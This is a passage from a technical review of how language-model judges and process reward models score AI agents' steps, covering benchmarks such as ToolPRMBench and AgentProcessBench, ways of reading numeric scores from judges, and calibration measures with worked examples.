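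Zhang and colleagues tested WebArbiter on WebPRMBench, a benchmark they built from 1,150 steps in four web environments. Each step has one correct action, taken from a successful attempt, and four rejected ones. The 7-billion-parameter version ranked the correct action first for 74.6% of steps, 9.1 percentage points more than prompted GPT-5. Random guessing would give 20%. When WebArbiter guided an agent on WebArena-lite, the agent's success rate was up to 6.4 points higher than with Web-Shepherd.

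Both stages mattered. Reinforcement learning without the first stage gave unstable results across environments, and removing the explicit principles made the judgments notably worse. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly amplified what the judge had learned from o3's arguments.

The reward in the second stage depends only on the verdict, not on whether the explanation is sound or led to the verdict, so a convincing explanation may not reveal why the judge preferred an action. WebArbiter also compares two actions instead of estimating a value. This suits search, but a developer who wanted a reward for each step would first have to turn the comparisons into numbers.

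### Gains on familiar tasks, losses on unfamiliar ones

These studies show that fine-tuning can make a small judge better than a much larger prompted one on tasks similar to its training data. The size of the lead may be out of date, since stronger models than GPT-4o and GPT-5 can now be prompted.

The evidence is less clear on other tasks. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites the ProcessBench benchmark as evidence that process reward models do worse than prompted models outside their training data. ProcessBench concerns errors in mathematical reasoning, so it tests correctness rather than foresight. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found that many reward models struggle with unfamiliar subjects, levels of difficulty and formats, especially those that return only a number. *Reward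 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that judges that write text generalize better, which fits the weak result for Web-Shepherd's pairwise version on WebArena.

AgentRM is partly an exception. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on WebShop alone, its score fell by 34 points on ALFWorld and 44 on ScienceWorld. When they instead fine-tuned a judge on WebShop alone and let it choose among five attempts, those scores rose by 6 and 16 points. The general judge also raised scores on most of the six environments absent from its training. The score on BabyAI rose from 52.1 to 70.6, but the score on a set of planning puzzles fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

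A judge trained on one agent's behavior can also hurt another agent's performance on some tasks. AgentRM learned from the behavior of a LLaMA model, and it improved the average score of every other agent the researchers tried. But Qwen2.5-14B's score on a set of database queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3. Its average over all nine environments still rose by 7.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

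Reinforcement learning produces this kind of change continually, because every update makes the agent less like the one whose attempts supplied the labels. *ARCO* (2026) trains the judge and the agent together to address this. Its judge writes criteria for each step and scores the step against them, and the criteria and scores both adapt as the agent changes.

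## How accurately judges tell good agent steps from bad

Web-Shepherd did very well on a benchmark that its own developers built with items similar to its training data. It is better to test many judges on the same items, mostly from tasks they haven't trained on. Researchers have published several benchmarks of this kind since 2025, which differ in what counts as a good step and in whether the judge can see what came after it.

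### A right action against a plausible wrong one

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 items built from four test sets for agents that call tools, such as file commands. The judge reads the history and two possible next actions, then picks the one it thinks is correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge doesn't see what either action leads to, and it isn't asked to predict whether the task will succeed.

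In one item, the agent has found the files with "test" in their names, and the user now wants some of them copied into a backup folder. One action calls the copy command with full file paths, and the other only changes the current directory. Changing the directory is right because the copy command in this environment works only on files in the current directory.

For some pairs, Li and colleagues took the right action from a reference solution and the wrong one from a model that acted differently at the same point. For others, a language model found the first mistake in a failed attempt and proposed a correction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on every pair, and people checked some of the split votes. Human reviewers agreed with 96 of 100 verified pairs.

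The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 17 judges. The columns are the four source test sets.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
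| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate reasoning | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

The judge trained by reinforcement learning has the highest average, but it had trained on other items from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On GTA and ToolTalk, which were new to it, it averaged 79.0%, compared with 92.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.9% for GPT-5. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged much less, at 64.9%, and training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning lowered its average to 56.0%. Web-Shepherd and three judges made for mathematics scored close to chance overall.

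All three commercial models did worse than guessing on BFCL, even though GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped verify the labels. Perhaps many of the items resemble the copy command, where the wrong action would work on most computers. Mistakes in the labels could also explain the scores.

### A label for every step

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tool-using tasks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but contributes little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it. The judge reads the whole attempt but is told to rate each step only on what the agent knew at the time. That instruction is probably hard to follow, given how much the ending affected JEV's scores in Liu and colleagues' tests.

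In one attempt, an airline customer says she is a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. The agent confirms the delay and offers her $50 "as a Gold member" before opening her account, which lists her as a regular member. The human label is −1 for the offer and +1 for every other step. Gemini 3 Flash gave every step +1. GPT-5.2 correctly gave the offer −1, but it also gave −1 to three later steps, taken after the agent had noticed the discrepancy.

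Gemini 3 Flash was the best of 20 judges, matching 81.6% of the labels when it reasoned before answering. Based on the published label shares, a judge that always answered +1 would match about 63%. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower than this.

Fan and colleagues analyzed the errors of two judges. Both gave +1 too readily and had the most trouble with neutral steps. The researchers suggest that the usefulness of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example from whether the agent uses what it found. If so, these steps are hard to judge partly for the same reason that value is hard to forecast.

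They also measured how often a judge correctly identified the first mistake in an attempt, or correctly found none. The table shows five of the models that took the test both with and without reasoning (Gemini's lower setting was minimal reasoning):

| Judge | Steps, without | Steps, with | First mistake, without | First mistake, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 81.6 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
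| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 75.9 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 40.7 | 46.0 |

Reasoning helped four of the five models find the first mistake, but not GPT-5.2, whose step accuracy on the BFCL tasks fell from 71.6% to 64.9%.

No judge can be measured more precisely than the labels allow. Two annotators labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767:

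κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion. If one of the two was right in each disagreement, the average annotator matched the final labels on about 94.5% of steps, so the best judge was about 13 points behind a trained person. The annotators could see labels from three language models while they worked, which may have raised their agreement. But they clearly weren't just copying the models, since the final labels matched the models' labels on only 67% to 72% of steps.

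### Verdicts on whole attempts

A judge can also rate an attempt as a whole, in hindsight. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 attempts by web agents as successes or failures. The paper ranks 12 language-model judges by precision, the share of attempts a judge called successful that the experts had also labeled successful. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached 69.8%. A judge that called every attempt successful would have a precision equal to the agents' success rate, which ranged from 0% to 55% across the agents and environments compared.

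In a typical error, an agent was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but stopped without buying it, and the judge reported a purchase. The judges were much worse at spotting harmful steps. When GPT-4o mini warned that an agent had taken an unnecessary action with possible side effects, such as buying an unwanted product, the warning was correct about 7% of the time.

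Programs that check results by fixed rules, the usual alternative to language model judges, had a precision of 83.8% but recognized only 55.9% of the successes, while GPT-4o recognized 83.1%. One program rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because its rule accepted only the name. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the verdicts in the subset they both labelled.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on CUAStepBench, a deliberately hard set of 278 attempts by computer-using agents. It measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases that the judge finds). On whether the attempt succeeded, GPT-5.5 scored 77.9, not far below a human expert's 82.2.

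People also labelled each of the 5,634 steps as correct or not, and about 500 were errors. The best step judge, a system that combines DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, found 43.0% of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged were correct. Its F1 on erroneous steps was 45.7, compared with about 16 for flagging every step. Its F1 on the final verdict was 74.9, which suggests that a judge that sees the whole attempt can often detect that an agent failed without identifying which step was wrong.

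*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, in which a judge compares two complete attempts at the same request. In a planning item, the user may change the request midway while the worse attempt keeps following the old plan. In a recovery item, the worse attempt may repeat a failed call unchanged. Language models labeled which attempt was better in each of the 1,171 pairs, using a scoring guide for each kind of task. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs independently, and their agreement with each other (κ) ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests.

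Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%. Among the top judges, size, fine-tuning and reasoning made little difference. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter judge that returns only a number scored 69.2%, GPT-5 68.5%, the small Qwen3-4B 67.4%, and the best judge fine-tuned to reason 66.5%. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.5% in its ordinary version and 68.6% in its reasoning version. With this many pairs, gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. Accuracy varied widely by task, however. GPT-5 chose correctly in 84.8% of the safety pairs but only 45.8% of the hardest planning pairs.

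Wang and colleagues report that accuracy held up on inputs below 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. That drop must rest on few pairs, because the longest single attempt had fewer than 30,000 tokens and the average in every category was below 7,000. The effect of length looks milder when the pairs are grouped by number of turns. Prompted judges scored 60.2% on attempts of up to five turns and 65.8% on those with more than 30, while judges that return only a number fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. Long attempts seem to be a clearer problem for judges that return only a number.

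### A correct step with a low value

Would a judge with perfect scores on these benchmarks be a good source of approval? Not necessarily, as a constructed item shows.

An agent has 12 actions left to move 40 photos into an archive folder, and it knows a command that moves one file. It can either move the first photo or open the tool's help page, which describes a command for moving a whole folder. After moving the first photo, it usually continues one photo at a time and runs out of actions, so it succeeds in 10% of attempts. After opening the help page, it succeeds in 70%.

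Under Fan and colleagues' scheme, moving the photo would probably get +1, because it is a valid call that brings the task closer to completion. Opening the help page moves no photos, so an annotator could reasonably give it 0. Li and colleagues' method could also treat moving the photo as the right answer if a reference solution moved the photos one at a time, unless the verifying models rejected it.

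Suppose the agent moves the photo 80% of the time and opens the help page 20% of the time. Then

V = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22

The photo has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12, and the help page has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.22 = 0.48. A judge that reproduced the labels exactly would have 100% accuracy but would steer the agent away from the better action. The judge could have detected the problem from the history alone, since 12 actions are too few for 40 photos.

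A step's correctness and its long-term value sometimes agree. Changing the directory in the ToolPRMBench item copies no files, but it is labeled correct because the copying depends on it. Li and colleagues also had judges choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher benchmark scores improved the agent's results more, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse. The labels clearly carry some information about outcomes, but a judge could fail on most items like the one with the photos and still have a high benchmark average if such items are rare.

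### Labels based on what followed

The Action Judge benchmark comes closest to testing long-term value. For *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 decisions from web research, command-line work and software engineering. The judge receives the history and the agent's proposed reasoning and action. Before the action runs, the judge predicts whether it will be critical (it closes a gap that must be closed to reach the solution), exploratory (it usefully reduces uncertainty) or noisy (it leads nowhere or in the wrong direction). In the photo example, opening the help page would count as critical or exploratory.

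The judge predicts a step's value without seeing how the attempt ends, whereas the language models that set the labels examined the complete attempt. Sun and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. Random guessing would score about 33 if the classes were equally common. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.9, the best of five general models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A fine-tuned judge with 35 billion parameters scored 70.5 and led by at least 10 points in each of the three areas.

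So larger general models haven't caught up here, although they had on the parts of ToolPRMBench that were new to the fine-tuned judge. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues trained their judge on labels made in much the same way as the test labels. Its advantage may come partly from skill at forecasting and partly from familiarity with where the labelling models draw the line between exploratory and noisy steps. Human labels on a sample of the items would help separate the two.

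The choice of attempts also limits the test. Sun and colleagues drew the decisions from verified attempts and kept only successful ones for the training data. In a successful attempt, the agent recovered from every bad step, so a judge trained or tested on such attempts is seldom shown a step that ruins the task. For example, putting a cold mug in the cabinet would appear mainly in attempts where the agent later took it out again.

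None of these benchmarks gets its labels by letting the agent continue many times after each possible action and measuring how often it succeeds. Comparing a judge's ranking of the actions with those success rates would directly test how well it judges their value.

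## Ways of getting a number from a judge

A judge can take most of these tests by picking an action or a label, but a developer needs a number for every step to train an agent. The same judge can supply that number through different readouts, which are rules for turning its answer into a number. Some readouts lose many of the distinctions the judge can make. Most of the evidence on readouts comes from judges that rated finished answers, so it shows how much of a judgment a readout preserves but little about how well a judge foresees the results of an action.

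### A number in writing

The simplest method is to ask the judge to write a score on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Judges use few of the values on a fine scale, so it helps less than one would expect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Two responses got the same score 67% of the time, and among four candidates, the top one nearly always tied with another.

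*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring answers from 1 to 5, gave the better answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%. The two answers therefore tied in 42.5% of pairs, and the worse answer scored higher in 7.4%.

Ties matter in training because an agent learns from differences between scores. Suppose a judge gives both heading for the microwave and putting down the cold mug a 4. Training compares each score with the average for that situation, so both actions get 4 − 4 = 0 and neither becomes more likely, however often the agent tries them. The loan monitor in the MONA experiments had this effect when it rated almost every summary 0.

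A developer can ask for a written probability instead, such as 0.7. This puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge still has to give a single number, and it may give round ones more often. Liu and colleagues compared written probabilities with the probability of the word "Yes" on agent steps, giving Qwen3.8-27B the progress question and the whole trajectory. With written probabilities, the model left 80.8% of the useless actions out of the bottom of its ranking, compared with 51.3% with the probability of "Yes". The section on calibration covers whether written probabilities match observed frequencies.

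### The probabilities behind the answer

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. If the judge has to answer Yes or No, a developer can read those two probabilities and calculate

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score adds the probabilities of spelling variants. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The written answer would be "Yes", which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes as a one-bit degradation of the same information. This method requires a model or service that returns token probabilities, and a commercial service may return them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

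In this example, the remaining 0.20 belongs to other openings, such as "The", and the division leaves it out. Probabilities of 0.03 for Yes and 0.01 for No would also give 0.75, although this judge would most likely have started with something else. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how often judges start with something other than a verdict when asked to name the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did so on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for two other small models. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly returned whichever response was shown first. Overall accuracy still changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so the problem mainly affects measurements of bias. The paper recommends reporting how often a judge starts with a verdict, which is easy to check and needs no labels.

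The same idea works on a scale with more levels. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the scores 7, 8 and 9. The mean is

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.7

while the most likely score is 7. For another step, the judge assigns the same probabilities to 7, 6 and 5. The most likely score is 7 again, but the mean is 6.3. Taking the most likely score produces a tie, and taking the mean produces a gap of 1.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves the general point that the most likely score can merge distributions that a mean keeps apart. The Yes-or-No score is the special case with two levels, 0 and 1.

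*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readouts on the same four judges. Each judge scored one response at a time, from 1 to 9. A judge was right about a pair if it gave the better response the higher score, and a tie counted as half right. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences.

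| Judge | Most likely score, reasoning first | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning first | Mean, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Across all settings, the mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain nearly all of the gain. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. That should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or about 4 points, which matches the difference in the table. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

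A finer scale was not a substitute for taking the mean score. With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (on 20% of pairs), and Llama's still tied on 24%. There may be no best scale. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each scale was best at least once, but the mean beat the most likely score in most runs.

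Taking the mean of a judge's distribution over scores discards the shape of that distribution. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 9 both have a mean of 5. This is appropriate for estimating value, since value is itself an average over good and bad outcomes. A bigger problem is that the mean is in units of the rating scale, not probability. A mean of 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 9 is 84% of the way up the scale, but it doesn't imply an 84% chance of success.

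Mean scores are also rarely equal, so a developer has to decide how much a small difference should count. If two actions score 4.1 and 3.9, subtracting the average leaves 0.1 and −0.1. Then dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with outcome rewards, would give 1 and −1, the same result as for scores of 5 and 3. This would amplify noise along with any real preference. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average but didn't divide, so near-equal scores from JEV changed the agent only slightly.

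### Reasoning before the readout

In the table, the judges were mostly less accurate when they reasoned before scoring. Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the readout was the mean and 1.4 points when it was the most likely score.

The likely cause is that a judge's reasoning settles its answer before it gives one. Suppose 70% of the arguments a judge might write about the cold mug end in "this is a mistake". Once it has written one of them, it will answer No with a probability close to 1, and if it writes instead that the mug is now halfway to the goal, it will answer Yes with a similar probability. Either way, the token probabilities no longer reflect the 70–30 split. Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing on RewardBench. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and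 0.039 with it.

Those judges wrote only a brief explanation, three of the four were small, and the researchers tried one reasoning prompt per setting, so the result doesn't show that judges shouldn't reason. The newer models that Subramanian and Shen and colleagues tested gained a good deal from reasoning when there was something to work out. Reasoning can improve the verdict while making the probability attached to it less informative, and which effect is larger depends on the judge and the task.

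### Repeated samples and checklists

Asking the judge several times and averaging its scores can recover the spread that a single answer loses, because each sample may follow a different argument. This also works when a service does not provide token probabilities. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) notes that either repeated sampling or probability weighting would make even a yes-or-no format effectively continuous.

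Averaging sampled scores takes more queries and adds some noise, whereas reading the token probabilities gives the exact mean in one query. In the example with a mean of 7.7, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.78, so the average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.78/√10 ≈ 0.25. With five yes-or-no samples, the average can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so ties return.

The share of checklist items met is a coarse score, because four yes-or-no items allow only five values. Web-Shepherd avoids this by adding up the probabilities of "Yes" and "In Progress". The MONA coding judge gave each test 1, 0.3 or 0 points before averaging.

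A checklist usually measures the share of the task that is complete, so the credit for a step is the change in that share. If the restaurant agent has found a free table and now confirms step-free access, the share rises from 1/4 to 2/4 and the step gets a credit of 0.25. Every item counts equally, however hard it is. If the page instead shows that the entrance is not step-free, the agent has learned something essential, but the step gets no credit because no further item is complete.

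### Comparing actions

Instead of scoring one action at a time, a judge can say which of two it prefers. The usual way to turn preferences into scores is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If f(a) and f(b) are the scores of two actions, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(a) − f(b)))

Solving for the difference gives the log-odds of the preference:

f(a) − f(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

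Suppose the judge prefers heading for the microwave to putting down the cold mug with a probability of 73%. The difference between their scores is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0. If the judge also prefers putting down the mug to looking around again with a probability of 73%, heading for the microwave scores 2.0 higher than looking around, and the rule predicts that the judge would prefer it with a probability of 88%. A developer can ask the judge for that comparison too, to check whether its preferences are consistent.

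Like the pairwise loss, the rule determines only the differences between the actions' values, so no number of comparisons within one situation can show whether the actions are all good or all hopeless. For example, if the agent has only one action left, it can't both heat the mug and deliver it, so both options have a value of 0, but the judge may still prefer the microwave.

Choosing between actions requires only the differences between their scores, and a developer can center the scores to get something like an advantage. If the agent picks each of the two actions half the time, the centered scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The signs are right, but the true advantages in the earlier example were 0.1 and −0.1. Log-odds measure the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the improvement is tiny. A 99% preference for a step that raises the chance of success by one percentage point gives a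 log-odds difference of 4.6. A unanimous preference gives an infinite difference, so a developer who counts votes has to cap or smooth the result.

Comparison seems to be more accurate than separate scoring for strong judges. When GPT-5 compared responses directly on 7,000 pairs, it almost always chose one, even though the prompt allowed ties, and this recovered distinctions that its 0–100 scores had hidden. Using the mean readout without reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 90.5% when it compared responses instead of scoring them separately, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 79.3% to 68.6%. They suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both responses together.

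Each comparison was run in both orders, because judges are sensitive to order, as a later section describes. In one three-option test, Llama's accuracy was 56.7% when a verdict was taken from each order and the two were then combined, and 73.1% when the probabilities were averaged first. A judge that gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders may still be more confident in one of them, and averaging the probabilities can use that difference.

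The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of candidate actions. Eight actions make 28 pairs, which take 56 queries if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring each action separately takes eight. A judge could instead rank the whole list in one query, which worked well for GPT-4o.

### Choosing Before Acting

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines comparison with absolute values for agents that call tools. Its judge is a fine-tuned model that estimates the value of a proposed call before the call is made. A pilot analysis examined points where agents had tried different tools in the same context. At 49% of these points, the tool that the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative.

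The difficulty is that a log contains only the call the agent made. The researchers therefore built pairs of calls from three sources:

- Logs in which agents made different calls in the same context, with each call's later success rate as its value.
- A simulator that runs no real tools. It gives every tool and every transition between tools a random probability of working, based on the logs, and multiplies the probabilities along a path.
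- A prompted language model, which sees the actual call and a plausible alternative in one prompt. It imagines a short continuation of each and answers 1 or 0 for whether the task gets done.

The last comparison was repeated five times, and each call's value is the average of its five answers. If the model answers 1 four times for one call and twice for the other, their values are 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4. This avoids the main weakness of a plain preference, because the model judges both calls side by side but can still answer that both will fail.

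The training loss penalizes errors in each value and, separately, errors in the gap, similar to what AgentPRM does for consecutive steps. The judge also outputs a confidence. At every step, the agent proposes three calls and makes the one with the highest value × confidence. It would therefore choose a call with a value of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8 (product 0.48) over one with a value of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 (product 0.45).

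For training, the researchers averaged the judge's values over the whole attempt, weighted by confidence. This average made up 60% of the reward, and a score for matching reference solutions made up the rest. Every step shared this reward, so a step got credit for high scores that came later. The judge's values were foresight judgments, but the training wasn't myopic and the scores didn't act as approval in MONA's sense.

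The table gives success rates in percent, with the best of 11 other methods for each setting.

| Benchmark | Calls per task | Qwen2.5-7B, best other | Qwen2.5-7B, new method | Llama-3.1-8B, best other | Llama-3.1-8B, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolathlon | 13.5 | 32.7 | 47.8 | 38.4 | 45.1 |
| TOUCAN | 3.2 | 32.7 | 54.2 | 38.6 | 47.1 |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 6.4 | 43.2 | 48.3 | 53.0 | 55.7 |

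The average gain is 9.9 points, but GPT-4o judged which attempts succeeded, and the success rate includes attempts it rated only partly complete. The tools were also simulated.

The full method had an average success rate of 49.7%. This fell to 43.9% without the language model's comparisons and to 38.6% without the crude simulator's pairs, so the language model's comparisons helped less than the simulator's. The rate was 41.9% without the gap term and 42.8% with one candidate per step instead of three.

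Li and colleagues also tested the judge on new pairs from the logs. On TOUCAN, the average error in the predicted gap was 0.48 after training on values alone and 0.21 after the full training. The improvement is large, but the judge is still imprecise, since they count a gap of 0.15 as a strong effect. On Toolathlon, which has the longest tasks, the correlation between predicted and observed gaps rose from −0.13 to only 0.31. A judge can evidently learn to estimate values without learning the differences between actions, which are what the agent needs.

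### Matching the readout to the use

Only the order matters when you rank candidate actions in one situation. Direct comparison is the natural choice if the judge is strong and there are few candidates. If the judge is small or there are many candidates, taking the mean over score tokens uses less compute and is probably more accurate. Written scores are the worst option because the top candidates often tie.

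Adding approval to an immediate reward is more demanding because the two numbers must be in the same units. Suppose a shortcut earns 0.3 immediately and leaves a 40% chance of a final reward of 1, while a detour earns nothing immediately and leaves a 60% chance. The totals are 0.7 and 0.6, so the shortcut is better. But if the developer instead adds the log-odds of a 73% preference for the detour's prospects, which are about 1.0, the detour wrongly wins by 1.0 to 0.3. The most suitable readout here is the normalized probability of Yes on the value question, or an average of several samples if the judge needs to reason. A mean score can also work if the developer first sets how much reward each point on the scale is worth.

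Comparisons within a situation can't rank steps from different tasks, because each situation has its own unknown zero point. The judge has to score every step separately, using the same question and scale. Even then, a higher value score may only reflect an easier task. To credit the steps, the developer can subtract the average score for the task, as Liu and colleagues did. That correction isn't available when deciding which of two tasks is more likely to fail, so the decision depends on how well the judge's probabilities match what actually happens.

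## Calibration of value predictions

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the steps it scores 0.7 should lead to success. A claim of calibration needs to name the policy that chooses the actions after the step, because the chance of success depends on that policy. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the correct score for a partial solution as the probability that a particular language model will reach the right answer from there.

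Suppose a judge gives 0.65 to walking to the microwave. The agent that supplied the judge's training examples succeeds from there 60% of the time, but the agent now in training succeeds only 40% of the time. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits such an error into two parts:

0.65 − 0.40 = (0.65 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.40)

The judge's own error is 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 comes from the change of agent. Even if a judge were perfectly calibrated for the old agent, its predictions for the new one would be 0.20 too high.

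### Two measures, worked on ten predictions

The table shows ten scores from an invented judge and how each attempt ended.

| Prediction | Score | Success | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
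| 10 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted score and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The squared errors here add up to 2.40 over 10 predictions, which gives a Brier score of 0.24.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with frequencies. Three of the five steps with a score of 0.8 led to success, and so did one of the five with a score of 0.4. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives

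ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.2

Scores can take many values, so researchers group them into bins, often ten of equal width, before measuring calibration. They need far more than ten predictions because results from small samples vary by chance. Even if 80% of all steps with a score of 0.8 led to success, a random sample of five such steps would include three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

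A perfect forecaster has an ECE of 0 but usually not a Brier score of 0. If the true chance of success is p and the judge's score is c, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. At p = 0.7 it is 0.21, and no judge can get below that. The second term is zero when c = p, so a judge does best by giving its honest probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

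### A calibrated judge that knows nothing

Four of the ten attempts succeeded. A judge that gave 0.4 to every step would be perfectly calibrated on them, but it couldn't tell a good step from a bad one. Another judge might give 0.7 to the four steps that led to success and 0.6 to the other six. It would rank the steps perfectly but be badly calibrated, since none of the steps it scored 0.6 led to success.

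The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen step from a failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge in the first table | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
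| Always 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for successes, 0.6 for failures | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The constant judge has the best ECE, even though its scores contain no information about which actions are better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but here the constant judge still has a slightly better Brier score than the judge with perfect ranking. A developer could correct the scores of the judge with perfect ranking by replacing 0.7 with 1 and 0.6 with 0, but no such replacement would help the constant judge, because it gives every action the same score.

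Some judges give nearly the same prediction for every task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small Qwen agent for the probability that it would complete its task. In one test with random sampling turned off, it answered exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks.

### When training needs calibration

Ranking candidate actions needs no calibration, as Park and colleagues note, because only the order counts.

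Miscalibration affects training on differences between scores almost as little. Liu and colleagues centered JEV's scores on the group average, so the same error of 0.2 on every step would have canceled out. But doubling every gap between scores would have doubled JEV's influence relative to the outcome.

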